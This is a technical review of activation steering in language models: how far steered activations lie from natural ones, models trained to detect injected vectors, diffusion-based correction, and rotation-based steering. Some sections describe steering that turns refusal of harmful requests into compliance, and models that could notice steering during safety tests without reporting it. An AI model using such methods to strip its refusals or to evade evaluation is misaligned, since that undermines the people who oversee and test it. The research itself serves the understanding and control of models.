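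In the second, more informative part of the test, Mishra and colleagues took the token whose natural activation was closest to each steered one and joined these tokens into a prompt. In most cases this reproduced the original prompt exactly, and in the others only a few tokens differed. For instance, when asked how someone could get ahead quickly in their career, the steered Llama-3.2-1B recommended sabotaging people who stand in the way. The tokens nearest to the steered activations formed the original question, which the unsteered model answered by recommending clear goals, new skills and a strong network.

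A little geometry explains how the nearest prompt can be the original even when the steered activation is far from it. At the layer where the experimenter adds the vector, a prompt token's activation moves from h to h + αv, so its distance from h is the length of αv. Another token's activation h′ is closer only if

αv·(h′ − h) > |h′ − h|² / 2

A steered activation h + αv is closer to another token's activation h′ than to the original activation h only if αv points far enough towards h′. For example, if h is (0, 0), h′ is (3, 0) and αv is (0, 10), the steered activation is 10 away from h and about 10.4 away from h′. The original token is still the nearest, even though the steered activation is far from both. The test therefore suggests that the two steering vectors moved activations in directions in which changing a token hardly moves them. This held even at high strengths in the models where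 Mishra and colleagues varied the strength.

Different activations can still lead to the same text. When Mishra and colleagues put a steered answer into the prompt and told Llama-3.2-1B to copy it, the model reproduced it word for word, but its activations didn't match the steered ones. The theorem, which is about activations, doesn't imply that steering produces any text that prompting couldn't.

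### Unreachable and far away

Steering damages fluency more as its strength increases, but the theorem applies equally to vectors of every length. It therefore doesn't show that steering causes this damage by producing activations that no prompt can produce. In exact arithmetic, adding a vector a billionth of an activation's length would also nearly always produce such an activation, yet it would have no noticeable effect on the text.

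The countability of natural activations doesn't determine how close the nearest one is to a steered activation. Fractions are countable and none equals √2, but there are fractions as close to √2 as one likes. If prompt length is limited, there are only finitely many natural activations, so there must be a gap between a steered activation and the nearest natural one, but the theorem doesn't estimate its size. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how closely a prompt could approximate a steered activation.

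Nikolaou and colleagues' results suggest what "close" could mean. They prove that SipIt still recovers the right prompt if each activation is shifted by less than half the distance between the two closest candidates for that token. A steering vector shorter than this would give activations that no prompt produces but that still clearly identify the original prompt. Natural activations can be very close together while remaining distinct. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest last-token activations among the 100,000 prompts were 0.129 apart at the middle layer and 0.620 apart at the last.

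An explanation of why steered models lose fluency has to involve how far and in which direction steering moves an activation. The idea of an activation manifold meets this requirement because it concerns distance from the region where natural activations lie, but it still needs separate evidence.

### Whether a model can detect an added vector

A model might be able to detect steering if the steered activation differs enough from natural ones. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report whether their activations contained an injected concept and, if so, which one. They added a difference-of-means vector at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and asked questions such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?"

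The training used LoRA and vectors for 500 concepts. In half of the detection examples, the model had to name the injected concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. An eighth used a random vector of the same length as a concept vector, and the model was supposed to answer that there was no injection. The remaining eighth had no vector. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the models' other abilities.

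The table shows the results for 121 concepts that were not in the training data.

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named the concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
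| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models raised a false alarm in the main test, which had 125 trials without an injection. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would still have about a 28 per cent chance of raising none in 125 trials, so this result doesn't prove that the rate is zero. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa varied the token that received the vector, though, Gemma 2 9B reported injections in 4 to 6 per cent of clean trials. When they instead trained and tested it with injections a quarter of the way through the layers, it reported an injection in every clean trial, so its reports were no evidence of an injection.

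Detection depended strongly on strength. Gemma 2 9B detected nothing at a strength of 0.5, 56 per cent of injections at 1 and 94 per cent at 2. The researchers had predicted a sharp rise from a simple statistical model, in which the visibility of an added vector is

α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ describes how activations normally vary. If v has length 1 and activations normally vary along it with a standard deviation of 2, then α = 1 gives 0.5 and the shift is lost in ordinary variation, while α = 10 gives 5 and the shift is obvious. This is a more useful notion of "far away" than plain length, because the same shift can be ordinary in one direction and extraordinary in another.

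However, the models did not learn to detect unusual activations in general. Gemma 2 9B correctly dismissed 94 per cent of random vectors, although these were as long as the concept vectors. It had been trained to dismiss them, so this doesn't show that such vectors are hard to notice. Clearer evidence comes from comparing vectors computed in different ways but scaled to the same length. The model detected 91 per cent of vectors from a logistic-regression probe, whose cosine with the difference-of-means vectors was 0.86, but only 1 per cent of those from principal component analysis, whose cosine was 0.29. It had learned to recognise vectors of the kind it was trained on, so its reports are a poor measure of how unnatural an activation is.

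Detecting a vector didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards specific wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave those answers more often after detection training. In Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1 to 39.6 per cent. Part of the reason is that strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, and an incoherent response doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55 per cent of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's responses were incoherent, whereas the trained models stayed fluent. The researchers weren't testing why steering harms fluency, but this is what one would expect if the harm comes partly from later layers not having been trained on steered activations.

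The training also sharply lowered some models' benchmark scores. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent on MMLU, and from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Applying the LoRA changes at 90 per cent of their full size kept detection intact and raised the scores to 58.0 and 33.2 per cent.

Safety researchers who steer a model during a test usually assume that it can't tell. This is reasonable for many current experiments but unsafe as a general rule. The low detection rates before training suggest that these models seldom report an injection when asked, and Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite earlier tests on Anthropic's Claude models that also found unreliable detection without special training. But a model can register something internally without reporting it, and the detection training took only about four hours per model on a single processor.

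### What steering reveals about ordinary computation

Interpretability researchers often steer a model to find out how it works without steering. If adding a "plural" direction makes the model write "are" instead of "is", they infer that the model normally uses this direction to choose the verb. Mishra and colleagues warn that this inference may rest on internal states that don't occur under ordinary prompting.

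The theorem alone isn't a good reason to reject the inference, because it applies to harmless changes too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions, including difference-of-means vectors, regularly move activations away from the natural distribution. Even combining parts of natural activations can do this. If natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other can give (1, 1), which lies outside.

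Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures from natural activations from pernicious ones. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if the rest of the model uses only the first number of an activation, changing the second has no effect, however large the change. A pernicious departure activates a pathway that natural inputs never activate. Suppose a unit activates only when its input exceeds 10, but natural inputs never raise it above 8. If steering raises it to 12 and the unit happens to promote "are", the model produces the expected word through a pathway it doesn't normally use. Whether a departure matters also depends on the claim. The experiment would still show that adding the vector produces "are", but not that the model normally produces "are" this way.

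In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how well distance can identify such cases. They planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally until an intervention activated a pathway. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" in one task and between "he" and "she" in another. The interventions included difference-of-means vectors at up to five times their original length. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to check whether each successful intervention had depended on them.

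Among the successes, the distance from the steered activation to its nearest natural neighbour was a poor guide to the mechanism. The score was the chance that a success through a planted pathway lay further from natural activations than a success through the model's normal mechanism, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task and never exceeded 0.62 on either task. The successes that relied on planted pathways were often closer to natural activations. Distance may still help to explain broken text, but a short distance does not guarantee that an experiment has used the model's normal mechanism.

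Liu and Chen propose checking the later layers instead. Their method reruns the steered model while holding each later MLP unit within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. It then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. If most of it disappears, the answer depended on abnormal activity. The method scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their natural ranges. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

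In GPT-2 and the Pythia models without planted pathways, the method found abnormal activity behind at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions. This is the best evidence here that steering can serve as the kind of causal test Jørgensen and Hansen defend, which shows what a direction does and not only what it detects. But the evidence comes from choices between two words, and the method could have missed abnormal combinations.

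Qwen2.5-7B was a partial exception. Liu and Chen trained an intervention to flip the model's answers while preventing it from using the direction that normally carries the information. On the "is" or "are" task, about 30 per cent of the intervention's successes depended on abnormal activity. An intervention optimised only for the right output can use any pathway that produces it, so success with a trained vector is weaker evidence about the normal mechanism than success with a simple difference of means.

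## Correcting steered activations with a model of natural ones

If steered text deteriorates because steering moves the model's activations too far from natural ones, moving them back should improve the text. Several recent methods are designed to do this, or to keep the activations natural in the first place. These methods are based on the activation manifold hypothesis, so their results are also evidence about whether it is true.

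### The activation manifold hypothesis

The hypothesis makes a claim about location and a claim about harm. Natural activations lie in a thin region of activation space, and the later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from that region. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, adopt both claims as assumptions. For inputs that the model handles well, they assume that the activation h at a given layer is almost always within a small distance ε of a low-dimensional set M:

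P(d(h, M) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is a small probability of failure. Low-dimensional means that a few numbers can specify a position in the set, as latitude and longitude specify a place on the Earth's surface.

A curved region would explain why weak steering does so little damage. Suppose natural activations lie on a circle of radius 10, and the steering vector is tangent to the circle at the starting point. A step of length 1 ends √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05 from the centre, or 0.05 off the circle. A step of length 10 ends √200 ≈ 14.14 from the centre, or 4.14 off the circle. Making the step ten times as long therefore moves the activation more than eighty times as far off the circle.

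Xu and colleagues rely on earlier studies for the claim about location, and they warn that the claim may fail for very large or diverse models. The claim about harm is harder to test, because increasing the steering strength both moves the activation away from natural ones and obscures more of its original content, and either could ruin the text.

### Training a model of natural activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on natural activations. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, in this case activations. They collected the training data by running Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on a billion tokens of web text and recording the residual stream at a middle layer.

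In each training step, they take a natural activation z₀, rescaled so that each of its numbers has mean 0 and variance 1, and mix it with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The noise level t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives z_t and t, and is trained to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Small steps in the opposite direction remove the noise. The network handles each token's activation separately, so it learns nothing about how the activations in a sentence relate to each other.

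Luo and colleagues checked the result by comparing 50,000 generated activations with real ones. They used the Fréchet distance, which is lower when the two sets have more similar averages and spreads.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Real activations compared with other real ones | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Diffusion model (largest trained) | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder | 1.99 | 6.91 |

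For the smaller Llama, the diffusion model came close to the limit set by sampling error. For the larger one, which Luo and colleagues used in most of their steering tests, it was only slightly better than the autoencoder. The measure uses only averages and spreads, so it can't show whether the region is thin or curved.

### Noising and denoising a steered activation

To correct a steered activation, Luo and colleagues rescale it, mix it with an equal amount of noise (t = 0.5), and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. They then undo the rescaling and pass the result to the next layer. The noise hides fine detail, including whatever made the activation unnatural, and the model fills in detail like that of the natural activations it was trained on. Starting with more noise allows a larger correction but erases more of the original content.

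Suppose activations have two numbers, each following a bell curve centred on 0. The first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second 0.1, so natural activations lie in a thin strip. Steering has produced the activation (2, 2), whose first number is large but not extraordinary and whose second is 20 standard deviations from its average. Mixing this activation with noise in equal parts gives (1, 1) plus half the noise. If the noise is (0.4, −0.6), the result is (1.2, 0.7). An ideal denoiser for this strip turns that into about (1.70, 0.14), which keeps most of the first number and almost none of the second. Averaged over all possible noise, the corrected activation is (1.41, 0.20).

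Correction worsens a model's predictions even when its activations have not been steered. When Luo and colleagues corrected unsteered activations in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's prediction loss on ordinary text rose by 0.051, or about 5 per cent in perplexity. In the instruction-tuned version, the loss rose by 0.086, or about 9 per cent in perplexity. The diffusion model had been trained only on activations from the base version. Rebuilding the activations with a sparse autoencoder raised the loss more, by 0.198 in the base version and 0.222 in the instruction-tuned version.

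### Steering with and without correction

Luo and colleagues tested the correction on three kinds of steering. The relative strengths in the table are multiples of the average activation's length.

| Steering towards | Model | Strengths | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 sparse autoencoder features | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 to 2.0, relative | 5 per feature, up to 128 tokens |
| Evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.2 to 5.0, absolute | 200 per persona, up to 128 tokens |
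| Positive sentiment | Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0 to 2.0, relative | 100, up to 20 tokens |

They also steered sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,000 sentence openings and a trained classifier instead of the language-model judge. For the features, the personas and this larger sentiment test, they plotted concept score against fluency over the range of steering strengths and found that correction gave a higher concept score at the same fluency. The gain was largest when the steering vector was longer than the average activation, which is stronger steering than most experimenters would choose.

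Their examples pair a corrected output with an uncorrected one of similar fluency.

| Steering towards | Strength without correction | Strength with correction | Fluency without | Fluency with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.56 out of 2 | 0.65 out of 2 |
| Evil persona | 2.0 | 3.0 | 34 out of 100 | 34 out of 100 |
| Positive sentiment (8B) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

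The sentiment row gives the average negative log-probability of the text, for which lower is better.

At these strengths, the corrected text expresses the concept more strongly but is still poor. When asked what should happen to criminals, the uncorrected evil persona began by weighing different opinions, while the corrected one immediately wrote about fear and agony. Both wrote broken sentences, consistent with a fluency rating of 34.

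The ratings also don't measure whether the model followed the instruction. In one example, Luo and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards proper nouns and significant dates and asked it to solve x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0. The uncorrected model listed pairs of numbers as multiple-choice options, while the corrected model invented a history of the equation, starting in 1983. The history fits the concept better, but neither response solves the equation.

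### Whether correction only weakens the steering

Correction undoes part of the steering, and it might work only for that reason, since weaker steering also makes text more fluent. In the two-number example, correction reduced even the unremarkable first number from 2 to 1.41 on average, so steering would have to be about 1.4 times as strong to keep that number at 2. In Luo and colleagues' paired examples, steering was 1.1 to 1.5 times as strong in the corrected runs as in the uncorrected ones.

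Comparing corrected and uncorrected steering at the same concept score, rather than at the same strength, can show whether correction does more than weaken the steering. Suppose uncorrected steering scores 1.0 for concept and 1.2 for fluency at strength 1, and 1.4 and 0.6 at strength 2. If corrected steering at strength 2 also scores 1.0 and 1.2, halving the strength would have given the same result. If it scores 1.0 and 1.5, correction has improved fluency more than halving the strength would.

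Luo and colleagues' curves support the second outcome. The corrected curves lay beyond the uncorrected one, meaning that where both methods reached the same concept score, the corrected text was more fluent. If correction had only weakened the steering, its results would have stayed on the uncorrected curve. This is good evidence that correction does more than reduce the strength, at least for short outputs from these models.

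Better diffusion models also gave better steering. Luo and colleagues trained versions with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters for Llama 3.2 1B, and found that the gap between the training loss and its estimated minimum halved with every 60-fold increase in compute. Concept and fluency scores for positive sentiment both improved as the loss fell. This suggests that an accurate model of natural activations matters, and that arbitrary smoothing wouldn't work as well. But this evidence is weaker than the curves, because the scores are averages over strengths of 1 and above. If the uncorrected steering was already past its best strength, weakening it would also have improved both scores.

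The curves don't show which part of the correction helps. Denoising changes an activation's length as well as its direction, and methods that only preserve length are simpler. Comparing the correction with those methods at equal concept score would show whether the diffusion model is worth the extra computation. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one processor, and the correction adds 20 passes through a large network for every steered token.

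### A formula for the decline

Xu and colleagues tried to predict how steering affects a model as its strength m changes. They start with a question and two written answers, one with the concept and one without it. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference measures how strongly the model favours the concept, and utility is meant to measure whether it can still produce a sensible answer. If P₊ is 0.06 and P₋ is 0.02, preference is log 3 ≈ 1.10 and utility is log(0.08/0.92) ≈ −2.44. Steering that only moved probability from one answer to the other would change preference but not utility.

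They then introduce a validity factor D, which is 1 when the later layers can process the activation normally and falls towards 0 as it leaves the manifold. For positive strengths,

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L₊)^(−p₊)

where m₊ is the strength at which the steered activation crosses the manifold, L₊ sets how far it can go before validity drops, and p₊ sets how steeply validity then falls. Negative strengths have their own three constants. The formulas for the two measures are

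preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b

utility = β′D(m) + b′

In both, D has its own fitted constants. Steering adds αm to preference directly but affects utility only through D, because Xu and colleagues assume the steering vector has almost no component along the utility direction.

For example, let m₊ = 0, L₊ = 16, p₊ = 1, α = 1, β′ = 4 and b′ = −2, with β and b both 0.

| Strength m | Validity D | Preference | Utility |
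|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 1.2 | −1.6 |

Preference rises almost in proportion to the strength at first, peaks at m = 4 and then falls, while utility falls throughout. The formula therefore reproduces oversteering. With p₊ = 1/2, preference would level off instead of falling.

Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using questions about psychopathy, questions about power seeking and ten AxBench concepts. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 if the curve predicts no better than the average, and negative if it does worse. The table shows their results for difference-of-means vectors. For the columns headed "new", they fitted the curve on training examples and tested it unchanged on others.

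| Model and test | Preference, fitted | Preference, new | Utility, fitted | Utility, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, psychopathy | 0.97 | −0.14 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gemma, power seeking | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, AxBench | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen, psychopathy | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Qwen, power seeking | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen, AxBench | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

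The utility curves usually carried over to new examples, so they can help predict how strongly a model can be steered before utility declines. The preference curves carried over less reliably. Xu and colleagues found similar shapes when they scaled up LoRA changes or direct changes to the weights, so the decline isn't specific to adding a fixed vector. Those curves sometimes carried over very badly, with an R² of −12.03 in the worst case.

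### Whether a good fit establishes the cause

The close fits are weak evidence for the manifold hypothesis. The utility formula has eight adjustable constants and the preference formula nine, and both describe smooth curves with one or two bends. Many other formulas with as many constants would fit about as well. Xu and colleagues also never measure how far a steered activation is from natural ones, but infer the distance from the decline it is supposed to explain.

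A different cause can even produce the same formula. Suppose v has length 1 and is at right angles to h. The steered activation h + mv then has length √(|h|² + m²), and Norm rescales it before each later layer reads it. As a fraction of the rescaled activation's length, the part along the original h is

|h| / √(|h|² + m²) = (1 + m² / |h|²)^(−1/2)

This is exactly D(m) with m₊ = 0, L₊ = |h|² and p₊ = 1/2. The part along v is proportional to m times the same factor, so it rises and then levels off, much as preference does. In this calculation, a large vector crowds out the original content, and no manifold is involved. The calculation simplifies a real model, where later layers keep adding to the activation, but it shows that we can't identify the cause from the shape of the curve.

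Another uncertainty is that the utility measure is the probability of two particular answers, so it also falls if steering makes the model write a different, equally good answer.

Luo and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because it intervenes on the activations. Crowding out could still explain part of their result, since denoising also removes much of the added vector. A cleaner test would use two steering vectors of the same length, both at right angles to h, the first in a direction where natural activations vary widely and the second in a direction where they hardly vary. The two should do similar damage if crowding out is the cause, but the second should do more if the manifold hypothesis is right.

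Xu and colleagues also used their analysis to develop a training method called SPLIT. It trains a vector to keep both written answers likely while making the one with the concept more likely than the other by a set margin. On the ten AxBench concepts, the vector scored 1.65 out of 2 in Gemma, compared with 1.56 for the best other trained vector and 1.06 for difference of means. In Qwen, it scored only 0.01 higher than the best other trained vector. SPLIT's training objective doesn't include the distance from natural activations, so its success is little evidence about the manifold.

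### Replacing the straight line with a flow

If natural activations lie in a curved region, a bending path could stay closer to them than a straight one. In the circle example, one straight step of length 10 ended 4.14 off the circle. Three steps of length 3.33, each in the circle's direction at the current position, end √(100 + 3 × 3.33²) ≈ 11.55 from the centre, which is 1.55 off the circle.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, steer in several steps like this with a method called FLAS. A small network v receives the current activation, the time t and a written description c of the concept, and computes the next step:

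hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

N is the number of steps, normally three, and T acts as the steering strength. The network is trained with descriptions of about 16,000 concepts, and learns to make answers that contain the described concept more likely. It can then steer towards a concept it was not trained on. Jin and colleagues list earlier flow methods, including TruthFlow, FlowSteer and ODESteer, which need contrasting examples and separate training for each attribute.

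On AxBench concepts left out of training, FLAS scored 1.015 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.113 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. Its lead is large in the smaller model but too small to mean much in the larger one, particularly because Jin and colleagues took the prompting scores from earlier papers, which may have used different concepts.

Taking several steps accounts for only part of the improvement. With one step, FLAS scored 0.837 in the smaller model, while difference of means scored 0.178 at the same layer on concepts from the benchmark. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training and from adapting the change to each token. Two steps raised the score to 0.970 and three to 1.015, and ten steps gave no significant further gain. The extra steps might help by letting the path bend or by giving the network more computation.

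The best paths FLAS found were curved and differed between tokens. In a version with ten steps, the early steps had a cosine below 0.25 with the later ones at higher strengths, while the later steps had cosines above 0.7 with each other. The total changes at different tokens had an average cosine of 0.294, whereas a fixed steering vector would give 1. These results don't show that the paths followed the manifold, because the training rewards suitable text and Jin and colleagues didn't measure how natural the activations were.

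FLAS doesn't remove the trade-off with fluency either. At T = 4, twice the highest value used in training, the concept score in the smaller model reached 1.33, but fluency was about 0.85 out of 2. Steering also made each token take 1.52 times as long to generate in the smaller model and 1.39 times as long in the larger one.

### Building the correction into the model

A model could also discard unnatural parts of an activation by itself. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the ParityTransformer, a language model designed mainly to be easier to interpret. Before each MLP, a sparse layer compares the activation with a large fixed dictionary of directions and selects the few that match best. The MLP receives only an activation rebuilt from those directions.

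Mack and colleagues steered the model with sparse layers at a range of strengths, following Luo and colleagues' procedure. Its highest concept score was about 0.23, compared with about 0.18 for an ordinary transformer, and its fluency fell more slowly than the ordinary transformer's as the strength increased. They suggest that the sparse layers discard the unnatural parts that steering adds. For example, if steering boosts a wedding feature and also adds a little to thousands of unrelated directions, a layer that keeps only the strongest matches would keep the wedding feature and drop most of the rest.

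They didn't test this explanation, and the model's design is consistent with only part of it. The sparse layers precede the MLPs but not attention, so attention still receives the whole steered activation, and the added vector stays in the residual stream. The higher concept score could also come from better steering directions, since the ParityTransformer uses its dictionary features in its own computation. Switching off the selection after the steered layer could separate these explanations, but a model trained with this selection might not work without it.

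Unlike denoising, this method can't be added to an existing model. Mack and colleagues trained versions with about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and estimate that the larger one takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary transformer of similar ability.

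## The direction and length of a steered activation

Adding a steering vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length. Many experimenters restore the original length afterwards, or rotate the activation instead of adding to it, because they expect activations of unusual length to degrade the generated text. Experiments that separate the two changes suggest that the change in direction causes most of the damage.

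### What addition does to an activation

Suppose an activation has length 100 and an experimenter adds a vector of length 50 at right angles to it. The new length is √(100² + 50²) ≈ 111.8, and the activation has turned by 26.6 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 50/100. Multiplying the result by 100/111.8 restores the original length without changing the new direction. The activation then has a component of 89.4 along its original direction and 44.7 along the steering vector.

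The same vector has a different effect on an activation that already points partly towards it or away from it. You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, give a formula for the change in length. If u is the steering vector scaled to length 1,

|h + αu| / |h| = √(1 + (2α(u·h) + α²) / |h|²)

For an activation of length 100 and α = 50, this gives the following lengths.

| Cosine between h and u | Length after addition | Turn |
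|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 132.3 | 19.1° |
| 0 | 111.8 | 26.6° |
| −0.5 | 86.6 | 30.0° |

Addition can therefore shorten an activation, and one strength setting produces different turns at different tokens.

Normalization rescales the activation before the next attention step, so that step receives the same input whether or not the experimenter has restored the activation's original length. Length still matters when the model adds the step's output to the residual stream, because an update of a given size changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one.

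### Rotating within a plane

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) controls the direction of a steered activation with an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. They tested it mainly on refusal of harmful requests.

The first step is to choose a plane, which all layers share. The difference between the model's mean activations on 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions, computed after every normalization step, gives two candidate directions per layer. The first axis, b₁, is the candidate with the highest average cosine similarity to the others. The second, b₂, is the main direction in which the candidates vary from layer to layer, adjusted to be perpendicular to b₁.

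They then take the part p of each activation that lies in the plane, turn it to the target angle θ, and leave the rest alone:

h' = h − p + |p|(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

For example, if the first two numbers of the activation h = (3, 4, 12) lie in the plane, then p is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Rotating to 0 degrees gives (5, 0, 12), and rotating to 180 degrees gives (−5, 0, 12). Both have length 13, like h. Rotation can give at most 5 along b₁, while addition has no upper limit.

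The adaptive version rotates only activations with a positive component along b₁. It would rotate (3, 4, 12) but leave (−3, 4, 12) unchanged. Activations from harmful and harmless instructions tended to have components of opposite sign along b₁, so this rule avoids rotating many activations that don't represent refusal. Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation after each normalization layer, which changes the input to attention and the MLP but not the residual stream.

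### Results around the circle

Vu and Nguyen tested six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters at 10-degree intervals. As the angle increased, the models went from refusing harmful instructions to complying and back again. The effect was weakest in Gemma-2-9B. When asked for a hoax website, Qwen2.5-7B refused at 20 degrees, complied hesitantly at 100 and complied directly at 200. At 300 degrees, it offered a website about spotting misinformation instead.

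They also ran six shortened benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, common sense and school mathematics, while steering with the adaptive version. Five of the models stayed close to their unsteered accuracy around the whole circle and sometimes exceeded it. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so a change of a few points means little. The exception, Qwen2.5-3B, lost accuracy on all the benchmarks between 160 and 280 degrees. Part of its loss in mathematics came from correct answers that weren't in the expected format, which happened often.

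Vu and Nguyen attribute the drop to feature interference. A model may represent more concepts than it has non-overlapping directions for, so a plane chosen for refusal can also contain parts of other concepts, which the rotation then strengthens or weakens. They expect the problem to be worse in smaller models. In line with this, the non-adaptive version often made the two 3-billion-parameter models incoherent, while the larger ones stayed coherent at every angle.

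But they didn't identify a competing concept in Qwen2.5-3B, and another test suggests that this model is simply fragile. When they rotated activations in a random plane, the other five models hardly changed, but Qwen2.5-3B behaved erratically and often wrote incoherent text. Activation length can't explain the drop in either case, because rotation never changes it.

The choice of plane also made a large difference. Vu and Nguyen compared their fixed plane with one that contains b₁ and the activation itself, so it differs for each activation. The table shows the highest average perplexity at any angle, measured with the unsteered model.

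| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane | Plane through the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.6 | 4.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 2.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 17.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 15.7 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2 | 2.3 | 35.1 |

The size of the change is a simpler explanation than interference, which Vu and Nguyen again blame. A plane through the activation contains the whole activation, so rotating to 0 degrees replaces everything the model had computed about that token with the refusal direction. The fixed plane probably contains only a small part of each activation. On the benchmarks, rotating in the plane through the activation lowered accuracy sharply except near 90 degrees, which fits this explanation because rotation there only removes the component along b₁. Both kinds of rotation preserve length, so preserving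 length doesn't prevent damage.

Rotation didn't steer more strongly than addition. In the plane through the activation, adaptive rotation and carefully tuned addition had identical scores on HarmBench, a classifier of harmful answers, in all six models. Rotation's advantage was convenience, since it needed one angle while addition needed a separate strength for each layer.

### Turning the whole activation

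Spherical steering, the method of You and colleagues, rotates the whole activation part of the way towards the steering vector. Its strength t is the fraction of the angle between them that the rotation covers. If the two are at right angles, t = 0.3 rotates the activation by 27 degrees, which is almost the same as adding a vector half as long as the activation and rescaling the result to the activation's original length. A gate limits the steering to tokens whose activations point far enough towards false answers.

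You et al. argue that an activation's length carries little information about truthfulness. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average activation lengths for true and false answers differed by less than 1 per cent at every layer. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, their method raised the model's average multiple-choice score from 38.2 to 53.2 per cent, compared with 42.0 per cent for the best competing steering method.

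Strong rotation still made the written answers much less informative. When You and colleagues increased the maximum rotation at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.4 to 1.0, the truthfulness score rose from 48.8 to 96.9 per cent, but the informativeness score fell from 96.5 to 11.7 per cent.

### Direction and length tested separately

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) compared six steering rules in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for positive sentiment, and CivilComments for toxicity. For each dataset, they computed a difference of means from 256 pairs of texts and steered at a layer three-quarters of the way through the model.

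An activation's direction is described by its cosine with the steering vector, here called its alignment γ. The steering rules differ in how they affect the activation's length and in what they keep constant across tokens.

| Rule | Length | Same for every token |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Changes | Added vector |
| Rescaled addition | Preserved | Added vector before rescaling |
| Matched addition | Changes | Final alignment |
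| Spherical steering | Preserved | Final alignment |
| Fixed-angle rotation | Preserved | Angle of the turn |
| Scaled spherical steering | Multiplied by β | Final alignment |

Matched addition uses the strength each token needs to reach the target alignment. For an activation of length 100 at right angles to the steering vector, a target of 0.7 requires adding 98, which increases the length to 140. Spherical steering produces the same direction but keeps the length at 100, with components of 70 along the steering vector and 71.4 along the original direction. At a target of 0.3, the two rules barely differ, because matched addition increases the length by only about 5 per cent.

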